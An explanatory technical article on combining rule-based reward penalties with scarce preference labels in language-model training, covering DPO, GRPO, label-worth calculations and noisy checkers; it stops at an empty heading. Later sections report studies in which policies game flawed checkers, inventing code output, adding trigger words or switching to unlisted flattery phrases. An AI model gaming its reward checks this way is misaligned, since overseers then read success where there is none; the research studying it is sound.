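# Rule-based reward penalties and preference data when training labels are scarce

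## What rule penalties and preference labels are

Preference labels and rule penalties are two kinds of feedback for training a language model after it has learned to predict text. A preference label records which of two outputs to the same prompt somebody judged better. A rule penalty is an amount that the training program subtracts from an output's reward when an automatic check finds that the output breaks a written rule, such as one against offering financial advice.

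Rule penalties and preference labels both exist because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. Preference labels avoid this problem by having people compare answers. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert notes that people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write the good one. But these labels are expensive. Lambert puts a small contract with a data vendor at about $500,000, and expects the team to throw out more of the early batches than of the later ones. A rule takes little effort to write, and a program can apply it to every output a model produces in training, so researchers are interested in how much of the labelling it could replace.

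### Training on preferences

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) divides the standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), into three phases. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on examples of good answers. They then sample two answers from it for each of many prompts, and a person picks the better one. Labellers often use a graded scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but developers commonly reduce each rating to a choice of A or B before training. The choice is only relative, so labellers may pick an answer as better even when both are wrong.

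Turning choices into scores takes a statistical assumption. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a hidden score $r(x,y)$ and sets the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ at

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points about 95%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to every answer to a prompt changes nothing.

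A reward model is a network that estimates these scores. Developers usually build it by adding a layer that outputs a single number to the fine-tuned language model. They then train it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the formula above. In the third phase, the language model (now called the policy) generates answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. This phase maximises the average score minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's output probabilities differ from those of the model it started as. The KL penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto one high-scoring answer.

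For the third phase the long-standing choice of algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which keeps each update small. PPO judges an answer against an expected reward, and it needs a second network, the critic, to supply that expectation. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the critic is often as large as the policy itself. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) does without it. As the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes the method, the policy writes a group of $G$ answers to the same question and the group's own scores serve as the baseline. In the simplest version the advantage of answer $i$ is

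$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G} r_g,$$

and training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. (The original version also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.) If every answer in a group earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that group.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. They showed that the best policy under the KL-limited objective determines the reward it was optimised for, up to a term that depends only on the prompt:

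$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model it started from. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference in reward between two answers to the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels and the developer can train the policy on the pairs with an ordinary classification loss. Each step raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and the step is larger when the policy ranks the pair incorrectly. DPO computes no separate reward during training from which a penalty could be subtracted, so a rule can normally influence DPO only through the choice of pairs.

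### Subtracting a penalty

With a reward available, the arithmetic of a rule penalty is short:

$$R(x,y) = R_{\text{model}}(x,y) - \sum_i w_i\, v_i(x,y).$$

$R_{\text{model}}$ is the reward model's score, $v_i$ is 1 if the output breaks rule $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_i$ is a positive weight. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) uses this form with a weight of 0.5 for every rule.

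Suppose a user asks whether they can return a library book a day late, and the policy writes two replies. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| Text | "Great question! Yes, and I have already let the library know." | "Yes, but many libraries charge a small fee for each late day." |
| Reward-model score | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Rule 1: no opening flattery (weight 0.5) | broken | kept |
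| Rule 2: no claim to have acted in the world (weight 1.0) | broken | kept |
| Reward after penalties | 0.3 | 1.2 |

On the reward model's scores alone, reply A leads by 0.6, which implies a 65% chance that a person would pick it. In a GRPO group of these two replies, A has an advantage of +0.3 and B of −0.3, so training would make the flattery and the false claim more common. After the penalties, the advantages are −0.45 for A and +0.45 for B, so training would make them less common. This reversal depends on the penalty weights. With the flattery rule alone, A would still lead, 1.3 to 1.2.

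Choosing weights is hard because reward-model scores have no natural unit. A penalty of 0.5 can dominate one reward model's scores and be negligible next to another's. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, faced this problem when they trained Sparrow, a DeepMind dialogue agent, on human preferences and 23 written rules. They rescaled the preference score and the rule score separately, each by its own running mean and standard deviation, before adding them.

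The penalty only partly replaces preference labels, because the formula still includes $R_{\text{model}}$, which depends on them. Baldo and colleagues, for example, used a reward model based on annotations by clinical psychologists for clinical counselling, one of their two tasks. Without $R_{\text{model}}$, the reward would only penalize rule violations, and an empty reply violates no rules. A developer who wants to drop preference labels altogether therefore needs some other positive signal, such as a test of whether the task was completed.

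### Other ways for a rule to enter training

Instead of subtracting from the reward, rules can produce the preference labels. Lambert gives a simple example in which a prompt asks for a poem about a goldfish with every sentence starting with the letter g. The developer generates one poem with that condition in the prompt and one without it, then labels the first as the winner. *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models* (Hauptvogel, Ostendorff and colleagues, 2024) uses small functions that each compare two responses on one feature, such as length or the number of offensive words, and either pick a winner or abstain. A statistical model then weighs the functions' votes to produce a weak label, which is expected to be wrong fairly often. *SAGA* (Fakharzadehjahromy, Wiman and colleagues, 2026) scores a model's own continuations mainly with a grammatical parser, pairs high-scoring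 ones with low-scoring ones, and trains on the pairs with DPO. It discards pairs whose scores are too close, because a small parser error could flip the winner. Converting rules into preference pairs loses some information, since a pair records which output won but not how badly the other one broke the rule.

Rules can also constrain a reward model during training. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Prior Constraints-based Reward Model Training for Aligning Large Language Models*, address a weakness in the usual training loss, which keeps widening the score gap between the preferred and rejected outputs even when the two barely differ. They measure the similarity of each pair, by length or by meaning, and set a ceiling on the score gap that is lower for more similar outputs. An extra term in the loss narrows any gap larger than half the ceiling. When similarity was measured by meaning,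 the reward model's accuracy rose from 54.9% to 56.5% on dialogue and from 72.2% to 72.6% on summaries. These gains are small, and the method saves no labels because every training pair still needs a recorded choice.

The remaining route, penalizing individual actions, matters for agents, which are models that carry out tasks through a series of actions such as shell commands or phone calls. A penalty on the whole output lowers the probability of everything the agent did, including the good steps. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) instead uses a rule engine to inspect each action as it happens, and penalizes only the words that make up the offending action.

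Such a penalty can also let GRPO learn from groups that would otherwise provide no training signal. If four attempts at a task all fail with reward 0, every advantage is zero. If one of them also ran a forbidden command, and the training program subtracts a penalty of 1 from its reward, the group's mean becomes −0.25. That attempt then has an advantage of −0.75, and the other three have +0.25 each. The policy learns something about the command, but not how to do the task.

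### Checkers, and how good they are

Each of these methods relies on a checker to determine whether an output broke a rule. Program code is the most predictable kind because it gives the same result every time, but it can only test what someone has managed to express in code. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) lists several code checks for agents that pad out their work. One penalises the third consecutive run of the same command, and another penalises a script that only prints fixed text.

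A parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of a sentence, goes slightly further in checking language. It also gives the same result each time it checks a sentence, but what counts as a successful parse can vary considerably. The Icelandic parser that Fakharzadehjahromy and colleagues use rejects errors of case and agreement. Their Danish check requires a single main verb, a subject and at least five tokens (words or punctuation marks), so it tests whether the clause is well formed but can miss other mistakes.

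The practical way to check a rule such as "do not be judgemental" is to have another language model answer a yes-or-no question about each output. People could answer it too, but not at the required volume. Baldo and colleagues trained for 200 steps with 512 outputs per step, or roughly 100,000 outputs to check in one run. Accuracy depends heavily on which model does the checking. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of graders of four sizes at OpenAI, with average accuracy ranging from 44% for the smallest to 94% for the largest.

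Two measures describe a single rule. Its coverage is the share of cases on which it gives a verdict instead of abstaining. Its accuracy is how often that verdict, when there is one, agrees with the judgement the developer trusts. Hauptvogel and colleagues measured both on a tenth of HH-RLHF, a collection of about 169,000 human comparisons from the AI company Anthropic. Four of their nine rules show the spread:

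| Rule for picking the better response | Coverage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 88.5% | 52.4% |
| Typical phrases of good and bad responses | 27.9% | 54.4% |
| Fewer harmful words | 4.4% | 57.8% |
| Fewer offensive words | 1.3% | 60.0% |

The length rule applies to nearly every pair but is barely more useful than a coin toss, which would score 50%. The offensive-word rule scores 60%, but it applies to only 1.3% of that sample, or about 220 pairs, so its score has a margin of error of several points. A rule's accuracy also depends on the data. On MT-Bench, a smaller collection in which mostly graduate students compared the answers, the length rule agreed with the human choice 70% of the time.

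The trusted judgement in that table is which response a person preferred, whereas Mu and colleagues measured whether the grader correctly spotted a feature such as an apology. A grader can be nearly perfect at spotting apologies even if the rule about apologies is a poor guide to what people want, so a high score on one measure is not evidence of a high score on the other.

Coverage has a second sense for a whole set of rules, which is how much of what people want from the output the rules address. The length rule gives a verdict on 88.5% of pairs but measures only length. In the library example, both rules gave a verdict on both replies, but neither would have detected the error if reply B had been false. Glaese and colleagues acknowledged that their 23 rules were not comprehensive and would need substantial expansion before real-world use.

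### What is scarce, and which labels remain

"Low-resource" can mean several different shortages. In work on small languages, it means that few qualified annotators exist and nobody has built a large preference dataset. Icelandic is short of preference data but has good parsers. A company may simply be short of money. For an agent that places real phone calls, Li and Shi's example, trials are scarce because nobody can replay a call to a bank a million times, and a bad call may do irreversible harm. Experimenters also create scarcity on purpose. Hauptvogel and colleagues kept the original preference labels on between 1% and 10% of their larger datasets and treated most of the rest as unlabelled. A rule that helps with one shortage may not help with another. A parser reduces the annotation that Icelandic speakers must do, for example, but does not help an agent that can make only fifty calls.

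Rules seldom remove the need for labels entirely, because somebody has to test the checker on cases where the right verdict is known. Hauptvogel and colleagues needed labelled comparisons to find which features were associated with preference, and again to evaluate their rules. Mu and colleagues labelled 518 outputs by hand to tune the questions they gave their grader. Sparrow's checker was a model trained on people's ratings of rule violations, so it is closer to a second reward model than to a substitute for one. The parsers behind *SAGA* rely on decades of hand-annotated sentences, and three native speakers still compared outputs on each of 43 Icelandic pairs.

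Code checks come closest to needing no labels, since anyone can confirm that a command ran three times in a row. But the repetition may not be a fault. An agent waiting for a server to start may have good reason to run the same command again, and a person has to look at real cases to find out how often that happens. A rule therefore saves labels only if it replaces more of them than testing it requires, so one can try to measure its value in labels.

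## Theory: how many labels a rule is worth

Preference labels are noisy because people disagree and make mistakes, but the noise averages out as more labels are collected. An error in a rule never averages out, because the rule returns the same verdict however often a program applies it. Rules should therefore help most when labels are few, and a short calculation shows how quickly their benefit shrinks as labels are added.

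### Combining a few labels with a biased rule

Suppose a developer wants to estimate a single number, namely how many points higher people score a plain refusal than a refusal with a lecture attached. Each label gives the true number plus random noise of variance $s^2$, so the average of $n$ labels is unbiased and has variance $v = s^2/n$. The author of a rule guesses the same number and misses by a fixed amount $b$. If the developer puts a share $k$ of the weight on the guess and the rest on the labels, the expected squared error is

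$$(1-k)^2 v + k^2 b^2.$$

The best share is $k = v/(v+b^2)$, which brings the error down to

$$\frac{v\,b^2}{v+b^2}.$$

The table shows this calculation for $s^2 = 1$ and $b = 0.1$, which are illustrative values that do not come from any training run.

| Labels ($n$) | Error, labels alone | Error, best mixture | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.0091 | 91% |
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.0067 | 67% |
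| 100 | 0.01 | 0.0050 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.00091 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.000099 | 1% |

The best mixture has the same error as $n + s^2/b^2$ labels without the rule. The rule is therefore worth $s^2/b^2$ labels, here 100, at every value of $n$. An extra 100 labels triples a set of 50 but enlarges a set of 1,000 by only 10%. A rule with twice the bias would be worth 25 labels.

The best share depends on $b$, which the developer does not know. With 50 labels, the labels' average has a standard error of 0.14, so a bias of 0.1 would not stand out from the noise. The calculation therefore gives the rule the most weight when the developer has the least evidence that the rule is right. Keeping the same share as labels accumulate is also risky. If the developer still uses two thirds, the best share at 50 labels, when there are 1,000 labels, the error is 0.0046, more than four times the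 error of the labels alone. A penalty weight can likewise become too large once more labels have improved the reward model it was meant to correct.

### An exchange rate for weak labels

Rules that produce weak labels need a separate calculation, because a program can apply them to far more pairs than people could judge, and their mistakes may vary from pair to pair. Suppose a rule with coverage $c$ and accuracy $a$ is applied to $N$ unlabelled pairs. Assume that its mistakes are random, with the same probability on every pair it covers. Score each label +1 if it favours, say, the politer reply and −1 if it favours the other, and let $\mu$ be the average score that trusted labels would give.

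Each wrong verdict cancels a right one, so the rule's verdicts average $(2a-1)\mu$ instead of $\mu$. Dividing by $2a-1$ recovers $\mu$ but inflates the variance by a factor of $1/(2a-1)^2$. One weak label therefore carries about as much information as $(2a-1)^2$ of a trusted label, and the whole set is worth roughly

$$N \cdot c \cdot (2a-1)^2$$

trusted labels. This rate is for cases near chance, where people split almost evenly between the two kinds of reply. When they split 90 to 10, a verdict from a rule with 90% accuracy is worth 0.39 of a trusted label, not the 0.64 that the formula gives.

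With $N = 100{,}000$, a rule that covers 90% of pairs with 55% accuracy is worth 900 labels, while one that covers only 5% of pairs but with 90% accuracy is worth 3,200. Accuracy matters so much because the formula squares its distance from 50%. By the same formula, the length rule that Hauptvogel and colleagues measured on HH-RLHF, with 88.5% coverage and 52.4% accuracy, would be worth about 200 labels per 100,000 pairs.

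Testing the rule uses up some of the labels it saves. Putting 55% accuracy two standard errors above chance takes about 400 labelled pairs, nearly half of the 900 labels the rule was supposed to save. For a rule with 90% accuracy, ten labelled pairs that the rule covers are usually enough.

The formula fails when a rule's errors are systematic rather than random. A rule that prefers the longer reply makes all its mistakes on pairs where the shorter reply is better. A reward model trained on 90,000 of these labels learns to predict the rule, including its mistakes, and another 90,000 would only make it reproduce the same mistakes more precisely. These errors act as a bias, as in the first calculation, so the rule's worth stops growing at $s^2/b^2$ however large $N$ gets.

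The figure of 3,200 labels for the narrow rule is also misleading because all of them concern the same 5% of pairs, whereas a developer who bought 3,200 human labels could spread them over every kind of prompt. If the reward model makes mistakes equally often on all kinds of pairs, even a perfect rule for that 5% removes at most 5% of the mistakes, unless something the model learns there carries over to other pairs.

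### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Ratner, De Sa and colleagues (2016), in *Data Programming*, proposed a way to estimate the accuracy of rules without any labels. Developers write several labelling functions, the kind of small voting programs that Hauptvogel and colleagues later applied to preferences, and run them on a large unlabelled collection. A statistical model, usually called a label model, then weighs the votes. Each function's coverage and accuracy are unknown parameters of this model, and fitting it finds the values that make the observed votes most probable. The fitted model converts the votes on each item into a probability for each label, and developers train the final model on those probabilities.

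The votes can reveal accuracy because accurate rules agree with each other more often than poor ones do. Suppose three rules are right 80%, 70% and 60% of the time and make their mistakes independently. Two rules agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the 80% and 70% rules agree on $0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 62\%$ of items. The 80% and 60% rules agree on 56%, and the 70% and 60% rules on 54%. A developer who sees only these three agreement rates can work backwards. For any two rules,

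$$2 \times \text{agreement}_{ij} - 1 = (2a_i - 1)(2a_j - 1),$$

which gives 0.24, 0.12 and 0.08 for the three pairs. Hence $(2a_1-1)^2 = 0.24 \times 0.12 / 0.08 = 0.36$, and $a_1$ is 80%. It could also be 20%, since three rules that are all reliably wrong would agree just as often, so the developer has to assume that the rules mostly beat chance. With more than three rules there are many such estimates. *Comprehensively identifying Long Covid articles with human-in-the-loop machine learning* (2022) describes averaging the estimates from all available pairs of rules, after discarding pairs whose agreement could be luck.

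Ratner and colleagues proved that this can match hand labelling in how error falls with more data. Ordinary supervised learning needs a number of hand labels that grows roughly as $1/\epsilon^2$ to reach an error of $\epsilon$. In their theorem, the number of *unlabelled* items grows at that rate, while the number of rules stays fixed. The theorem assumes that each rule covers 30% to 50% of items and is right on 80% to 90% of those, that the rules err independently given the true label, and that an item's features add no information about the label beyond what the votes provide.

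These assumptions are at least plausible in the tasks the method was built for, such as finding sentences that link a gene to a disease. *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) describes a software system based on the same idea and reports results within 3.6% on average of those from large hand-labelled training sets. Preferences between chatbot replies fit the assumptions badly. Each verdict from a rule with 85% accuracy is worth about half a trusted label, and each verdict from a rule with 55% accuracy is worth a hundredth. Two independent rules with 55% accuracy agree on 50.5% of pairs, and distinguishing that from 50% by two standard errors takes about 40,000 pairs that both rules cover.

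A shared bias can easily outweigh half a percentage point of agreement. For example, longer replies tend to repeat more words, so a rule favouring length and a rule favouring low lexical diversity will often agree whether or not people like long replies. A label model that treats the two rules as independent will count this agreement as evidence that they are accurate. Ratner and colleagues let users declare such dependencies, but users have to know about them. The assumption about the votes is even harder to meet, because the rules must cover everything people care about that the text reveals. If people care whether a reply is true and no rule checks for truth, more unlabelled pairs will not help.

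### Rules as limits on a model's output

Data programming turns rules into labels. Posterior regularisation, which Ganchev and colleagues set out in 2010, turns them into limits on what the model may predict on average. Suppose a model assigns probability $p(y)$ to each possible output $y$, and $v(y)$ is 1 if the output breaks a rule. The developer chooses a tolerated violation rate, such as 5%, and the method finds the distribution $q$ that stays closest to $p$, in KL divergence, while keeping violations at or below that rate. The solution is

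$$q(y) \propto p(y)\, e^{-\lambda v(y)},$$

where $\lambda$ is just large enough to meet the limit. Training then moves the model towards $q$ and repeats. None of this needs a label for the item in question, so the rule can guide the model on unlabelled data while a few labels guide it elsewhere. Once the labels have taught the model to stay within the limit by itself, $\lambda$ falls to zero and the rule has no further effect.

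A rule penalty has almost the same mathematical form. When training maximises a reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the starting model, the best policy for a reward with one penalty of weight $w$ is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{(R_{\text{model}}(x,y) - w\,v(x,y))/\beta}.$$

The penalty multiplies the probability of each offending output by $e^{-w/\beta}$ before rescaling, so $w/\beta$ has the same role as $\lambda$. Posterior regularisation computes this strength from a violation rate the developer chooses, whereas with a penalty the developer chooses the strength and has to train the model to find out the violation rate.

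### When the checker makes random mistakes

So far the checker has always been right about whether an output broke the rule. A real checker has a true-positive rate, TPR, which is the share of real violations it flags, and a false-positive rate, FPR, which is the share of clean outputs it flags by mistake. A violation then loses $w \cdot \text{TPR}$ on average and a clean output loses $w \cdot \text{FPR}$. The expected difference in reward between them is $wJ$, where

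$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}.$$

Statisticians call $J$ Youden's index. If the checker's mistakes are random, the penalty multiplies the best policy's odds of a violation by $e^{-wJ/\beta}$. For example, suppose a model breaks the rule half the time, with $w = 1$, $\beta = 0.25$ and no other rewards affecting the result. A perfect checker ($J = 1$) reduces violations to about 2%. With $J = 0.5$ they fall to 12%, and with $J = 0.1$ only to 40%. Doubling the weight makes up for halving $J$ on average, but it also doubles the size of every mistaken penalty.

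At $J = 0$ the checker penalises clean and offending outputs equally often, so the penalty only adds noise. When $J < 0$, it penalises clean outputs more often than offending ones, so training makes violations more common. This could happen with a rule against medical advice if the checker looks for medical words. It might flag 40% of the replies that only tell the user to see a doctor but only 30% of those that confidently recommend a treatment.

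Most of the theory on noisy checkers comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program or model checks whether an answer is correct and gives a reward of 1 or 0. A "false positive" in RLVR is a wrong answer that earns the reward, which corresponds to a false negative under a penalty, where a violation escapes. $J$ is the same either way. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, collected error rates for two checkers on a set of mathematics problems. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) measured three publicly available reward models as checkers.

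| Checker | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based, mathematics | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language model, mathematics | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, mathematics | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM, mathematics | 21.6% | 32.4% | 0.46 |
| RM-Mistral-7B, code | 53% | 23.3% | 0.24 |

The researchers made the wrong answers for the three reward models by changing numbers in correct answers or adding bugs to them, so the rates may differ on mistakes a policy makes itself.

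Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, proved the basic result. If $R^*$ is the true reward and $\tilde R$ the one that the checker pays, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde R \mid R^*] = J R^* + \text{FPR}.$$

They also proved that $(\tilde R - \text{FPR})/J$ is an unbiased estimate of the true reward. This requires $J$ to be positive and the developer to know both error rates. It also requires the chance of an error to depend only on whether the answer is correct, not on its wording or the question. As $J$ approaches zero, the division makes the estimate very noisy. Cai and colleagues therefore offer a second correction, which needs only the rate of wrongly rejected answers and keeps the average update pointing in the right direction.

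Estimating a rule's error rates also takes labels. El Mansouri and colleagues proved that the number of checked answers sufficient to estimate $J$ within a given percentage grows as $1/J^2$. If a rule is equally accurate on both kinds of output, $J = 2a - 1$, so $J^2$ is the same $(2a - 1)^2$ that appears in the exchange rate. By their bound, about 630 correct and 630 incorrect answers are enough to estimate a $J$ of 0.59 to within 20% with 95% confidence. For a $J$ of 0.1, the bound is about 22,000 of each. The bound is cautious, but it implies that the checkers most in need of correction also take the most labels to correct.

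### Whether noise only slows training

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, asked whether a noisy checker merely delays learning or changes where it ends up. They modelled GRPO as a process that moves probability between a few kinds of answer, some right and some wrong. In the simplest version, with one of each, the probability $p$ of a wrong answer changes at the rate

$$\dot p = -\eta\, \frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\, p^2 (1-p)^2,$$

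where $\eta$ is the step size and $\sigma(p)$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything else on the right is positive, so the sign of $J$ decides the direction. With $J$ above zero, wrong answers die out; at zero, nothing changes on average; and below zero, wrong answers take over. The theorem assumes very small steps, fresh samples for each update and random errors, and it also needs the model to produce a right answer at least occasionally. It implies that any checker with positive $J$ eventually leads to the same place as a perfect one.

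Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on about 10,000 Python problems while randomly flipping the checker's verdicts. The model solved about 12.8% of the test problems before training.

| $J$ | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
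| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The runs clearly show the change of direction near zero, but they don't settle the claim about the eventual endpoint because they stopped after 1,410 steps with the curves still apart. The two rows at $J = 0.3$ also show that $J$ alone doesn't determine the result, since accepting wrong answers did more harm than rejecting right ones. The equation partly explains this difference. When few answers are right, a checker that rejects most answers gives few rewards, so $\sigma(p)$ is small and the push is stronger for the same $J$. The equation predicts that the opposite kind of checker does better late in training, but these runs were too short to test that.

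The shared endpoint also depends on leaving out the KL penalty, as Rad and colleagues did in their experiments. El Mansouri and colleagues proved that with a fixed KL penalty and positive $J$, a noisy checker leads to strictly lower final accuracy than a perfect one, however long training runs. Rad and colleagues' equations give the same result once they include the KL term, because training settles where the reward and the KL penalty balance, and a smaller $J$ weakens the effect of the reward. Preference training normally keeps the KL penalty, so a developer who adds rule penalties to it should expect a noisy checker to leave more violations at the end of training, as in the 2%, 12% and 40% above.

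In El Mansouri and colleagues' experiments on school mathematics problems, the small model Qwen3-0.6B scored 74.3% with a perfect checker, 69.4% with $J = 0.7$ and 48.4% with $J = 0.1$. Correcting for the checker's known error rates raised the last two scores to 71.2% and 56.3%. Gupta and Joshi caution that these runs left out clipping, PPO's usual limit on the size of each update, and that restoring it in a short test raised the uncorrected result by about 6 points. Some of the measured loss may therefore come from the training setup.

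Other results in the survey fit the theory less well. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when researchers flipped 30% of the rewards, although $J$ was still 0.4. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on a mathematics benchmark from completely random rewards, compared with 29.1 from true rewards. The theory predicts no gain from random rewards, because $J$ is zero. The benchmark may have been in the model's training data, since the model could complete more than half of the problems word for word when given the first 60% of the text. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, so it is unclear how well the figures for tolerable noise apply to other models.

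### Errors that a model can learn to exploit

Random mistakes are the favourable case, because a policy cannot learn to cause them. Suppose a checker for flattery searches for listed phrases, which cover 90% of the flattery in a model's replies and never appear in a clean reply. $J$ starts at 0.9, higher than for most of the checkers in the table above. Training removes only the listed phrases. If the reward model still favours flattery, the policy moves to phrases that are not on the list, and $J$ falls towards zero while the low penalty count looks like success.

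In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of error on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where a perfect checker is available for comparison. They changed the checker so that it also accepted any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to open with it and still mostly did the sum. When the word was "python", the model learned to write code and invent the code's output. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for a correct checker.

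Egashira and colleagues traced the difference to how often the model produced the trigger before training and whether answers containing it were better or worse than average. Common triggers that came with bad answers led to collapse. Rare ones that came with bad answers became rarer and did little harm, because learning to give correct answers did not reinforce them. The checker's initial error rate was a poor predictor of how well the model would perform after training. A checker that accepted answers slightly too high or slightly too low kept the model's performance mediocre. When the researchers changed it to accept errors on one side only, the checker made fewer mistakes at the start but produced a worse model, probably because it pushed every answer in the same direction.

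Wrongly rejecting good answers did less damage. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every correct answer in English, and the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese. Its arithmetic recovered, but its answers would not suit a user who wanted English. A penalty with false alarms could similarly lead the policy to avoid whatever harmless feature triggers them.

Correcting for known error rates does not solve this problem, because the corrections assume that the rates stay fixed and do not depend on the content. Gupta and Joshi report that Cai and colleagues' second correction failed on wrong labels built from the model's own mistakes, even with the true error rates supplied. Some access to a trusted checker did help. Egashira and colleagues found that using a perfect checker on one step in ten rescued most of the runs that had levelled off too early, while preventing collapse required using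 it on every second step. With 256 answers per step and 500 steps, that is 12,800 trusted verdicts for the early plateaus and 64,000 for collapse, on a task as simple as adding decimals.

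## Experiments that vary the number of labels

If a rule is worth a certain number of labels, an experiment can measure that number. The experimenter keeps the rules fixed, trains with more and more human labels, and checks how many labels a model without the rules needs to catch up. Few researchers have done this with preference labels for a language model. Hauptvogel and colleagues made the main attempt, but the better-controlled evidence comes from text classification and robotics.

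### Weak labels on top of human preferences

Hauptvogel and colleagues used their rules, which test length, readability, variety of vocabulary and keywords, to label the pairs they had treated as unlabelled. They then trained DeBERTa, a small language model, as a reward model on these weak labels and the original labels they had kept. The scores below are F1, a measure of accuracy on which a coin toss gets about 50.

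| Dataset | Human labels | Human labels only | With weak labels added |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 1,448 | 53.14 | 54.06 |
| HH-RLHF | 2,895 | 53.78 | 54.69 |
| HH-RLHF | 7,236 | | no gain |
| HH-RLHF | 14,472 | | no gain |
| MT-Bench | about 900 | 71.23 | 78.24 |

On HH-RLHF the rules helped when labels were few and stopped helping as labels were added, as the theory predicts. However, the gain in the smallest experiment seems larger than the theory predicts. That experiment left about 143,000 pairs to label weakly, so by the exchange-rate formula the length rule should have been worth about 280 human labels. Together with the rules for typical phrases, harmful words and offensive words, it should have been worth about 800, if the four rules make independent mistakes. But the weak labels raised the score by 0.92 points, while doubling the human labels from 1,448 to 2,895 raised it by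 only 0.64, so the weak labels seem to have been worth more than 1,447 human labels.

The five remaining rules may account for some of the difference, but luck could account for most of it. Hauptvogel and colleagues do not describe repeating runs with different random seeds or using a separate validation set. They tried several quantities of weak labels and apparently picked the best one by its score on the evaluation data. If they tried five quantities, none of which helped, and each score had a random error of half a point, the best score would still be about 0.6 points above the average. The results at 7,236 and 14,472 labels are more convincing, because even the best of several attempts there did not beat the human labels alone.

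The MT-Bench gain is much larger, as the formula predicts. At the length rule's 70% accuracy on MT-Bench, each verdict is worth 0.16 of a trusted label, about 70 times as much as on HH-RLHF. Hauptvogel and colleagues had no spare MT-Bench data to label, so they took prompts from other datasets, generated two responses to each, and labelled about 16,500 of these pairs with the rules. At 0.16 each, these pairs would be worth about 2,600 human labels, nearly three times as many as the researchers had.

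This result still calls for caution. The test set had only 386 items, so each score has a standard error of a little over 2 points, and the 7-point gain amounts to 27 items. MT-Bench also has only 80 distinct questions. Unless the data were split by question, the reward model had already seen many of the test questions in training. Always picking the longer response would have scored about 70%, roughly the same as the reward model trained on 900 human labels, so some of the improvement may come from learning more thoroughly that these judges like long answers.

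The other two datasets were versions of UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 rather than a person judged the answers. Some weak labels also helped there, but adding more beyond a certain number lowered the score. With 10% of the original labels on one version, the best result came from adding only 692 or 1,117 weak labels (the paper gives both figures), although tens of thousands of pairs were available. This would be expected if the rules make systematic mistakes, because 1,000 weak labels pooled with several thousand better ones have little influence on the result, while 50,000 would almost entirely determine it.

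Hauptvogel and colleagues left reinforcement learning to future work, so it is unknown whether any of these reward models would have trained a better policy. A reward model that favours longer answers might score a point higher on held-out pairs and still produce a worse policy, because the policy could exploit that bias by writing ever longer answers. They also tested rules only as a source of labels, and a developer who subtracts penalties directly from the reward might get a different result.

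### A penalty tested with 5 to 300 labels

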